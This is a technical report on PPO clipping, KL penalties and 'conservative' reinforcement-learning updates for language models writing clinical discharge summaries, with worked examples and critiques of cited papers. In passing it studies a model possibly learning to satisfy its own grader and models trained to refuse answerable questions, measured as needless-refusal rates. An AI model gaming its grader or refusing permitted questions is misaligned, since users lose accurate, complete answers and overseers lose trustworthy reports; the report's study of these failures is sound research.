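# Clipped and adaptive policy-gradient updates for fine-tuning language models in high-stakes domains

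## What does reinforcement learning change in a language model, and what makes an update conservative?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and is updated to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, when the model can already write fluently. The scores may come from people, a second model, or an automatic check, such as a test of generated code. Reinforcement learning is attractive in medicine and law because the score can reflect what matters there, such as whether the patient's record supports everything in a clinical note. But the scores are often wrong or incomplete, so the same training can damage what the model already did well.

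Many training algorithms therefore limit the size of each update. The best-known method is clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and video games. Developers of language models later adopted it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular descendant of the paper's algorithm, PPO, and researchers have since proposed limits that vary with the token, the answer or the prompt. Such updates are often called "conservative", but the word has at least three meanings here that are easy to confuse.

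### A discharge summary and its grader

For example, a language model can be trained to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. It receives the record of a patient who spent a week in hospital with pneumonia. A grader, usually another language model, splits each draft into individual claims and checks each one against the record.

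Suppose the record holds ten facts that belong in the summary, and the model writes three drafts. Draft A makes eight supported claims, covering eight of the ten facts. Draft B makes the same eight claims and adds two that the record does not support: a penicillin allergy and a follow-up chest X-ray in six weeks. Draft C makes only five claims, all supported, and leaves out the other five facts.

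Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained a real system much like this one, with a doctor–patient conversation in place of the record. For each note they computed two fractions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{claims in the note that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the note}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{source claims that the note covers}}{\text{all source claims}}$$

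The reward, the single number that training is meant to increase, was ten times the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, or $10\times 2PR/(P+R)$. The comparison below shows the three drafts' scores under this reward and under a simpler one that counts only precision. A draft's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the three drafts.

| Draft | Precision | Recall | Reward, both | Advantage | Reward, precision only | Advantage |
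|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, accurate | 1.00 | 0.80 | 8.89 | +1.04 | 10.00 | +0.67 |
| B: two unsupported claims | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.00 | +0.15 | 8.00 | −1.33 |
| C: accurate, half empty | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6.67 | −1.19 | 10.00 | +0.67 |

Under the combined reward, draft B scores slightly above average despite its unsupported allergy, because draft C lowers the average. Under the precision-only reward, the half-empty draft scores the same as the complete one. The reward determines the direction of the update before the model changes.

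With the combined reward, Jhaveri and colleagues raised precision from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692 on held-out conversations. The same grader supplied the reward and produced these scores, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy that grader. On a second dataset, they used GPT-5 as an outside judge. It counted fewer hallucinated statements in the trained model's notes, but its choices of the more factual note were split almost evenly between the two models.

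### From scores to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "discharged on oral", it might assign 40% to "amoxicillin", 25% to "doxycycline", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, these probabilities are the model's policy, its rule for choosing the next step. Lambert's *Lecture 3* describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token.

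Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that produce these probabilities. It does not write a fact or a rule into the model. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update based on the pneumonia case also changes what it writes about heart failure. An update can therefore do harm in cases very different from the one it was based on.

The basic formula estimates the direction in which to move the parameters, written $\theta$:

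$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after text $s_t$. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest, so the first factor points towards making that token more likely. The second factor, $A_t$, is the estimated advantage. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, with a strength proportional to the advantage's magnitude. The formula averages these pushes over all $N$ sampled tokens in the batch.

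Subtracting an average reward as a baseline makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The raw rewards here are all positive, so without a baseline the update would push every draft up, and poor drafts would become less likely only because good ones got a stronger push. The baseline does not change the expected gradient as long as it does not depend on which token the model picked, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out.

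In the simplest methods, every token in a draft gets the whole draft's advantage. The mistaken words "penicillin allergy" in draft B therefore get the same +0.15 as B's eight correct claims. Training can distinguish the error from the correct claims only over many more drafts, some with the allergy and some without it.

### Why reused drafts need a probability ratio

Writing and grading drafts takes time, so developers like to take more than one step on each batch. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes one to four steps as common practice. After the first step, the model in training (the current policy) differs from the version that wrote the drafts (the old policy).

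Say the old policy gave "amoxicillin" 40% and the first step raised it to 50%. In a thousand old drafts the word turns up about 400 times, where the current policy would have produced it about 500 times. Counting each old appearance 1.25 times makes up the difference. That weight is the probability ratio, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ standing for the old policy:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

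The ratio equals 1 for every token at the first step and drifts from there. In principle, the right correction is the ratio for the entire answer, the product of its token ratios. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that this product can grow or shrink exponentially with length. For example, 300 token ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 20. Practical systems instead apply each token's ratio separately, which corrects for the changed probability of that token but not of the text before it.

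The ratio corrects the weights but doesn't limit the step. Schulman and colleagues observed that taking repeated steps on the same samples with the basic formula often leads to "destructively large policy updates". When they kept the ratio but set no limit on it, the average score over seven simulated robot tasks was −0.39, where a random policy scored 0. A very bad result on one task made the average negative. Clipping addresses this problem by removing the incentive to move the ratio outside a set interval around 1.

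Even with a limit in place, reused samples are not as good as fresh ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared the gradient from fresh samples with the gradient that standard GRPO computes from reused ones. The two differed in size by only about 2% but pointed 47.4 degrees apart. An update of ordinary size can therefore still move the model in a different direction than fresh samples would.

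### Three meanings of "conservative"

A ratio describes one token. To compare two whole policies, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over the tokens that the first policy would write. It is zero when the policies agree exactly and grows as they diverge. If the first policy gives two drugs equal probability and the second gives them 60% and 40%, the KL is about 0.02. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy that developers usually make just before reinforcement learning starts. Many systems subtract a KL penalty from the reward, or add one to the loss, to discourage drift from that copy. Lambert warns students not to confuse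 the fixed reference model with the old policy, which is updated every batch or every few steps.

From here on, "conservative update" means an update that takes a small step, so that the current policy stays near the old one while it trains on one batch.

A whole training run may be conservative in the sense that it ends close to the reference model, but small steps do not guarantee this. If each batch multiplies a token's probability by 1.05, fifty batches raise it from 2% to about 23%. The distance matters because models that move farther seem to lose more of their earlier skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning runs, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71%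 of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a toy image task where they could train to completion. In the toy task, the size of the parameter change predicted forgetting much less well.

Other results are less consistent. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, though larger models lost less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between KL and lost instruction-following was often negative. Each of those correlations rests on only six runs, so they can't overturn the earlier finding, but they are reason enough to treat KL as a sign of possible forgetting rather than a reliable predictor of it.

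In the remaining sense, a summary is conservative when it hedges, leaves out doubtful claims, or states that the record has no information. Whether an update encourages this depends on the reward, not on the size of the step or the distance. The precision-only reward gave the half-empty draft C a positive advantage, so even a small step that raises "follow-up not documented" from 10% to 11% moves the model towards saying less, and enough such steps make this habitual. Under a reward for recall alone, drafts A and B tie, so B's two unsupported claims are reinforced as strongly as everything in A. One large step on that reward might raise "chest X-ray in six weeks" from 10% to 40%, making the model bolder in a single update. Swapping the rewards would reverse the effects of the small and large steps.

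In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on maths problems with PPO, changing only the mix of training questions between runs. The clip range (0.2 either side of 1), KL coefficient (0.001) and number of steps (200) stayed the same. When all the questions had answers, so that "I don't know" never earned a reward, the share of unanswerable word problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%. When they replaced a tenth of the questions with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward, the trained model declined 85%. The same limit on each step produced either a bold or a cautious model, depending on the training questions. The paper does not report how far each model moved from its starting point, so the runs may also differ in that distance.

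### Measuring hallucination, omission and overcorrection

A hallucination is a statement that the source material or the facts do not support. In the running example, the hallucination rate is one minus claim precision, so draft B, with two unsupported claims in ten, has a rate of 20%. An omission is a true and relevant fact that the summary leaves out. The omission rate is one minus claim recall, so draft C has a rate of 50%. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns in intensive care, adds a separate class, contradiction, for items on which the chart and summary disagree. In this report, contradictions count as hallucinations.

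A measured hallucination rate depends heavily on what the grader compares the draft with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines a hallucination as clinical information that a reference text neither contains nor implies. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 facts and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of them. For two language models, the figures were 65.4% and 63.5%. This does not mean that the physicians invented the rest, much of which may be follow-up plans, clinical judgement and things they learned at the bedside. Conversely, 3,574 facts from one of the models had support in the notes but did not appear in the physician's summary, and a grader given only that summary would have counted them all as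 hallucinations. Differences of this kind must explain part of the range in published hallucination rates, which runs from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation.

A low hallucination rate is also hard to interpret without the omission rate, because a summary can avoid unsupported claims by leaving information out. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation in a Dutch academic hospital, 6.8% of the summaries scored low on completeness because they omitted material rather than inventing it.

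Overcorrection is a change that goes further than the feedback warranted. For example, if the grader penalises a model for inventing an allergy and the model stops mentioning even real allergies, it has overcorrected. To detect this, evaluators need to compare results on the same cases before and after the update and count those that went from right to wrong. Average accuracy is not enough, because a model that rises from 80 correct cases in 100 to 84 may have fixed four and broken none, or fixed fourteen and broken ten. Some of the broken cases will be ordinary forgetting, so evaluators also need to check whether the new errors are of the kind the feedback pushed the model towards, such as omitting real allergies.

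For models that can decline to answer, the matching error is refusing an answerable question. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and reports refusal recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and refusal precision $P$, the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. With equal numbers, the share of answerable questions it refuses, or its needless-refusal rate, is $R(1-P)/P$. A model that refuses everything has perfect recall, a precision of one half, and a needless-refusal rate of 100%. Recall alone is therefore not enough to judge Shi and colleagues' cautious model, which declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions. The answerable questions in their tests were all mathematical, so the tests did not measure how many answerable factual questions it would also decline.

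### The hypothesis

Feedback on clinical text will remain imperfect, and automatic graders need checking too. *VeriFact* (2025) compared one grader with ground-truth labels on summaries for 100 patients, varying how many facts the grader retrieved and whether it searched one admission or the patient's entire record. A grader that searches only one admission will mark a true statement about last year's surgery as unsupported. In the pneumonia case, the doctor may have planned the chest X-ray in draft B but never written it down.

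The case for conservative updates rests on the hypothesis that limiting each update reduces the harm from noisy or incomplete feedback. This is plausible for random mistakes, because different batches push the model in different wrong directions, and a limit keeps any single batch from doing much damage before the rest offset it. With systematic mistakes, the limit may only delay the harm. For example, if the grader marks down every follow-up plan because the notes never contain one, each small step moves the model in the same direction. A fair test of the hypothesis must keep the reward and the training cases fixed and vary only the limit.

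## How does the PPO clip limit an update?

PPO trains the model to increase an objective, a number computed from the sampled drafts. The clip limits an update indirectly, by capping how much any one token can add to that number. Once a token reaches its cap, moving its probability further in the same direction adds nothing more. But PPO doesn't forbid the extra movement, and the clip has no effect on the first step after sampling. The reasons for this design lie in two earlier methods.

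### From a cautious mixture to a KL limit

Old samples show how good a word was in the texts that the old policy wrote. A changed policy writes different texts, where the old scores may no longer hold. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how small a step must be for an improvement to survive this mismatch. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy $\pi'$ that looks better on the old policy's situations and mixes a little of it into the old one:

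$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'$$

For small $\alpha$, the expected gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the possible damage in proportion to $\alpha^2$. A small enough $\alpha$ therefore guarantees an improvement if $\pi'$ is better on average, but the guaranteed step can be tiny. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, and the choices of $\pi'$ are better by 0.1 on average. Kakade and Langford's formula then gives $\alpha=0.0025$, so the new policy follows $\pi'$ about once in 400 choices.

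Mixtures of this kind are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by putting a distance between them in place of $\alpha$:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

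$J$ is the true expected reward. $L_{\text{old}}$ estimates it as if the new policy chose each word but the preceding text still came from the old policy. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, so maximising the right-hand side would hardly change the policy.

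The algorithm tested in "Trust Region Policy Optimization", TRPO, replaces the theorem's penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It maximises $L_{\text{old}}$ within that limit, with $\delta=0.01$ in all the paper's experiments. The limit applies to the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, because a separate limit for every state is impractical. With these two changes, the theorem no longer guarantees that an update will improve the policy, so TRPO can make a policy worse, although in the paper's tests it mostly improved steadily.

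*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models with a maximum over prompts, then switches to an average over the batch for the same practical reason. An average limit still allows a large change on a single prompt, which matters more when each prompt is a patient's record. An average KL of 0.01 over a hundred records could mean 0.01 on each, or 1.0 on one and zero on the rest.

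TRPO also requires a lot of computation. Each update needs the curvature of the KL around the old policy, then a line search that shortens the proposed step until the objective improves and the measured KL is within the limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that this computation grows with the size of the policy. The Atari network in the 2015 experiments had 33,500 parameters, while a language model has billions. PPO keeps TRPO's probability ratio but drops the constrained problem, so it needs only ordinary gradients.

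### The clipped objective

On a batch of samples, TRPO's objective comes down to the average of $\rho_tA_t$, each token's probability ratio times its advantage. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues changed it to:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the clip range, and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. The old probabilities and the advantages stay fixed while the model trains on the batch, so only the current probabilities change. Schulman and colleagues suggested setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2, though developers of language models have since tried other values. The clip function leaves a ratio inside the range alone and replaces one outside it with the nearest end, so 1.5 becomes 1.2 and 0.5 becomes 0.8.

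Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that each term simplifies to

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;A_t+\varepsilon|A_t|\big)$$

At a ratio of 1, the token contributes $A_t$. Clipping prevents the contribution from rising more than $\varepsilon|A_t|$ above that value, but doesn't limit how far it can fall. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with an advantage of −1 can contribute at most −0.8, but if its ratio rises to 3, it contributes −3.

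PPO's clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is always less than or equal to the unclipped objective. It fully counts any loss from changing the policy but counts gains only up to a cap, which is why it is called pessimistic.

The bound applies to the unclipped objective, not to the model's true performance. The unclipped objective is an estimate based on the old policy's texts and the grader's scores. If those scores are wrong, $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ can rise while the discharge summaries get worse.

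### Which tokens keep their gradient

When a token's contribution to the objective is flat, its gradient is zero, so the token doesn't affect the step. Whether the contribution is flat depends on both the ratio and the sign of the advantage.

| Probability ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Gradient survives, pushes up | No gradient |
| Between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ | Gradient survives, pushes up | Gradient survives, pushes down |
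| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | No gradient | Gradient survives, pushes down |

Outside the range, the gradient is nonzero only if the probability has moved the wrong way, meaning that a good token has become less likely or a bad one more likely. Without the minimum in the formula, the objective would be flat everywhere outside the range, and a bad token that had become much more likely would get no push back down. Hugging Face's course page *Visualize the Clipped Surrogate Objective Function* goes through all six cases correctly, but its closing summary omits these exceptions and gives the gradient as zero whenever the ratio is outside the range.

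A gradient that the clip doesn't remove also grows with the ratio. The gradient of $\rho_tA_t$ is $\rho_tA_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, so when a token with a negative advantage reaches a ratio of 10, the ratio scales its gradient by ten times as much as at the start, when the ratio was 1. According to the documentation of the software library DI-engine, a later variant called dual clip also clips very large ratios when the advantage is negative, which puts a floor on the token's contribution to the objective.

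### A worked example

Suppose the old policy gave the word "penicillin" a probability of 0.10 at its position in Draft B, the summary with the invented penicillin allergy. Suppose also that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and, for simplicity, that the advantage is either +1 or −1.

With the positive advantage, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.12 raises both the ratio and the token's contribution from 1 to 1.2. At 0.13 the ratio is 1.3, but the contribution is still $\min(1.3,\,1.2)=1.2$, so there is no incentive to raise the probability above 0.12. With the negative advantage, lowering the probability from 0.10 to 0.08 improves the contribution from −1 to −0.8. At 0.07 the contribution is still $\min(-0.7,\,-0.8)=-0.8$, so there is no incentive to lower the probability below 0.08.

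Suppose the probability has reached 0.15, a ratio of 1.5. Steps that favour other tokens can cause this because they change the same parameters. A single large step can also carry the probability past 0.12, because the training program computes the gradient before the step and the clip doesn't check where the step ends.

If the advantage is negative, the contribution is $\min(-1.5,\,-1.2)=-1.5$. The minimum selects the unclipped term, which pushes the token's probability down with 1.5 times the original force. If the advantage is positive, the contribution is $\min(1.5,\,1.2)=1.2$, the same as at a probability of 0.12 or 0.30. The term then has zero gradient, so it neither raises the probability further nor pulls it back towards 0.12. Liu makes the general point that every ratio from $1+\varepsilon$ upwards maximises the term equally well.

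Ratios do leave the clip range in practice, so developers often add a second safeguard. OpenAI's guide to the algorithm, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, describes stopping training on a batch once the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold.

The size of the advantage does not change the probability at which the clip removes the incentive for further change. Under the combined reward, draft B had an advantage of +0.15 and draft A, the complete and accurate one, had +1.04. For a word with an old probability of 0.10, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.12 in both drafts, although it is about seven times as strong in draft A. Under the precision-only reward, draft B's advantage was −1.33, so there would be an incentive to lower the same word's probability to 0.08.

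When a token's advantage is positive in some drafts and negative in others, updates can return its probability to the edge of the clip range. Suppose "penicillin" appears at the same point in ten drafts, six with an advantage of +1 and four with −1. Inside the clip range, the six outweigh the four, and the probability rises. Above 0.12, the top of the range, the six contribute no gradient while the four still lower the probability, so it returns to 0.12. When advantages vary like this, Liu proves that the best ratio is $1+\varepsilon$ if the average advantage is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ if it is negative.

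Disagreement among a noisy grader's scores helps by pulling the ratio back into range, which one-sided feedback does not do. But nine positive scores against one lead to the same 0.12 as six against four, so with enough steps the model moves as far on weak evidence as on strong evidence. The proof also considers one token's ratio in isolation. When Liu requires the probabilities of all possible tokens to sum to one, the best ratio can lie outside the range.

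### Why the first step is never clipped

Immediately after sampling, the current policy and the old policy are the same model, so every ratio is 1. This is inside any clip range, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, which is the basic policy-gradient formula given earlier. Clipping therefore doesn't limit the first step, whose size depends on the learning rate (the number that scales every step) and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). If that step is too large, clipping can remove the gradient that would push the policy further, but it can't undo the step.

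The number of steps that follow depends on how the developer divides the batch. PPO programs usually split it into minibatches, take one step on each, and may pass through the whole batch several times before they sample new drafts. Consider a batch of 64 drafts:

- One pass with all 64 drafts together gives one step, and clipping never acts.
- One pass with four minibatches of 16 gives four steps. The policy has already moved by the second, so clipping can act on the last three, even though no draft appears twice.
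- Two passes with the same four minibatches give eight steps, and clipping can act on seven.

The clip affects an update only if some probability ratios move far enough between steps to leave the clipping range. With a low learning rate, they may all stay inside it.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, recorded how often any token's ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.2 in training with PPO clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$. They were studying why language models can improve even with random rewards. At each step, the model wrote a small group of answers to one question and took a single update on them. In three sets of experiments, only 1,057 of 434,000 steps, about 0.24%, included even one token with a ratio outside that range. In an earlier set of 55 runs, none of the 27,500 steps did.

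In theory, the count should have been zero throughout. The newer experiments computed the old probabilities with the model in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, and small numerical differences between the two modes may explain the nonzero counts. The count also overstates the effect of clipping, because it includes tokens whose ratio was out of range but that still contributed a gradient.

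Readers therefore need to know the number of steps per batch and, ideally, the share of tokens that lost their gradient, because "PPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$" alone doesn't show that clipping had any effect. Language-model training commonly takes one to four steps per batch, and clipping can affect at most three of them. Suppose an experiment tested whether conservative updates reduce harm by comparing $\varepsilon=0.1$ with $\varepsilon=0.3$. With one step per batch, the two runs would be nearly identical, so a null result would not show whether a tighter limit helps.

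### Gradient-norm clipping is a different limit

The word "clipping" also refers to a separate safeguard that training programs often use alongside PPO. Gradient-norm clipping limits the length of the whole gradient $g$, a list with one number for each trainable parameter:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert$ is the gradient's length and $c$ is a threshold. Mao and colleagues used a threshold of 1 and a PPO clip range of 0.2 in the same runs. With that threshold, a gradient of length 5 would shrink to a fifth of its length and keep its direction.

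PPO's clip applies to each token separately, inside the objective. Because it removes some tokens' contributions and keeps others, it can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. Gradient-norm clipping applies to the finished gradient and makes no further use of the ratios or advantages. It can act on the first step after sampling, when PPO's clip cannot. But it doesn't measure how far the policy has already moved, so many steps can together move the policy far without any gradient exceeding the threshold.

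Gradient-norm clipping also doesn't set a firm limit on the size of a single step. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If clipping shrinks every gradient by the same factor, that average shrinks too, and the steps stay almost the same size. Gradient-norm clipping is mainly useful when an occasional batch produces a much larger gradient than those before it.

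### The 2017 comparison with KL penalties

The theory behind TRPO suggested a penalty on KL rather than a clip, so Schulman and colleagues tested both, and the version with no limit, on the same seven robot tasks. The penalty subtracted $\beta$ times the KL between the old and current policies from the unclipped objective. Language-model developers usually penalize KL from a fixed reference model instead. In one version of the penalty, $\beta$ stayed fixed. In the other, $\beta$ halved after an update whose KL fell below the target divided by 1.5, and doubled after one whose KL exceeded 1.5 times the target.

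Each setting ran three times per task, for a million time steps per run, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| KL penalty, adaptive $\beta$ | target KL = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty, fixed $\beta$ | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

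Every version with a limit scored far higher than the version without one, which scored −0.39. Clipping had the highest score, but with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it did worse than the best setting of either penalty. Each score is an average over only 21 runs and is reported without a margin of error, so the small differences in the table could easily be noise.

These results helped to establish clipping, but they are weak evidence about language models. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they chose continuous forces for robot joints rather than tokens. PPO's results on 49 Atari games were mixed. It had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, a more complicated algorithm. By the end of training, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also recommends PPO for its simplicity, since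 adding it to an ordinary policy-gradient program requires changing only a few lines.

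## Does clipping keep a model close to where it started?

Clipping doesn't keep a language model close to its starting point. Within a batch, it stops a token's own gradient from pushing the token's probability further once that probability reaches the edge of the clip range, but gradients from other tokens can still push it out of the range. The range is also re-centered on the updated model after every batch, so small changes can add up over a training run. Limiting the total change requires a separate control, usually a KL penalty, and a weak penalty may not be enough.

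### How a ratio leaves the clip range

Suppose "penicillin" has a positive advantage in draft B, the summary with the invented allergy, and its ratio has reached 1.2. Its own gradient is now zero. But the same batch also contains drafts about patients who really are allergic to penicillin. If the word is still inside its range in those drafts, the next step makes it more likely. That step can also raise the word's probability in draft B through the shared parameters, taking the ratio to 1.3 or higher, and the clip doesn't bring it back down.

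Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, were the first to state this problem formally. They proved that any small enough step moves a clipped token's ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that pushes that ratio outwards. This can happen because of similar samples or because of momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps. They checked more than a million samples from robot and game benchmarks, and the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task.

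Wang and colleagues also measured the ratios after training on each batch, with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Over 30% of the ratios were outside the range on three of six simulated robot tasks, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all six. Shared parameters cause this in language models too, but the percentages probably don't carry over, because language models' probabilities often move much less per batch. Mao and colleagues, who took one update per batch, found an out-of-range ratio in only 0.24% of steps.

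Although clipping is an imperfect limit, training failed on all the robot tasks when Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6 or removed the clip. They also tried a stronger limit, Truly PPO, which adds a penalty once the KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. Past that point, the objective slopes back towards the old policy instead of going flat. Truly PPO scored higher than PPO on five of the six tasks, by about 25% on a walking task, and slightly lower on a swimming task.

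### A ratio inside the range can hide a large change

The policy could change a lot even if every sampled token's ratio stayed in range. The ratio measures only the change in probability of the token the old policy sampled, not how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

Wang and colleagues proved that with three or more possible tokens, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one has no upper limit, even when the sampled token's ratio is within the clipping range. For example, suppose that after "allergic to" the old policy gave "penicillin" 10%, "latex" 45% and "nothing" 45%, and the sampled draft says "penicillin". If the new policy gives these words 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%, the ratio for "penicillin" is 1, but the KL divergence is about 2.4. TRPO allowed an average of 0.01.

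Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this is an extreme case involving a single data point. Over a large batch, other samples would include "latex" and reveal the change. They use an identity for total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

$$\text{average total variation}=\tfrac12\,\text{average of }|\rho_t-1|$$

If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, no more than 10% of the probability could move on average, but clipping doesn't ensure that the ratios stay in this range. The limit also depends on having enough samples. Long drafts soon diverge, so a batch may contain only one sample of what follows a particular sentence.

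The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a token whose probability falls from 99% to 80% with one whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1%. The first has a ratio of 0.81, inside the usual range, and the second has a ratio of 100. Yet if the probabilities of the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.18 for the first change and 0.01 for the second.

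### Drift across batches

The clip range is centred on the old policy, which is updated for each new batch. If the probability of "penicillin" starts at 10% and is multiplied by 1.2 in each of ten batches, it ends at about 62%, though no single batch took it out of range. The table assumes that the other tokens lose probability in proportion.

| After batch | Probability | Ratio to old policy | KL from old policy | Ratio to starting model | KL from starting model |
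|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.2 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.2 | 0.005 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 62% | 1.2 | 0.022 | 6.2 | 0.80 |

Ten successive 20% falls would leave a token at about a tenth of its original probability. Drift this fast requires feedback that pushes the probability in the same direction in every batch, such as scores from a grader that always penalizes mentions of real allergies.

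When sampling and training run in parallel, the model may change between writing a batch of drafts and training on it, and the clip can miss that change. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the program takes its old probabilities from the model as it stands just before training on the batch, the ratio starts at 1, so the clip acts only on changes made during that batch.

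### The guarantee claimed for SafeMed-R1

Some medical work has overstated the protection that clipping provides. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about medical images, including images that an attacker has subtly altered to cause mistakes. They used GRPO, the PPO variant that compares several answers to the same prompt. In an appendix, they write that its clipping "implicitly bounds the KL divergence", and they conclude from this that no update lowers expected reward.

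The counterexample with "latex" shows that the first claim is false in general, and the conclusion doesn't follow from TRPO's theorem either. The theorem guarantees that expected reward won't fall if the new policy raises a particular lower bound. Clipped training differs from that in several ways:

| The theorem requires | Clipped training has |
|---|---|
| A cost for the largest KL after any possible text | A cap on what each sampled token can add to the objective |
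| The old policy's true advantages | Estimates from a few graded answers per prompt |
| Exact averages over the old policy's texts | Averages over one batch |
| A new policy that raises the lower bound | A number of gradient steps, with no check on the result |

Pramana and colleagues' algorithm has one update line per round of sampling. If that line means a single gradient step, the clip had no effect. They also penalized KL divergence from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, with a coefficient of 0.05. They leave this penalty out of the objective they analyse, though the penalty may have done more than the clip to keep the model close to that copy.

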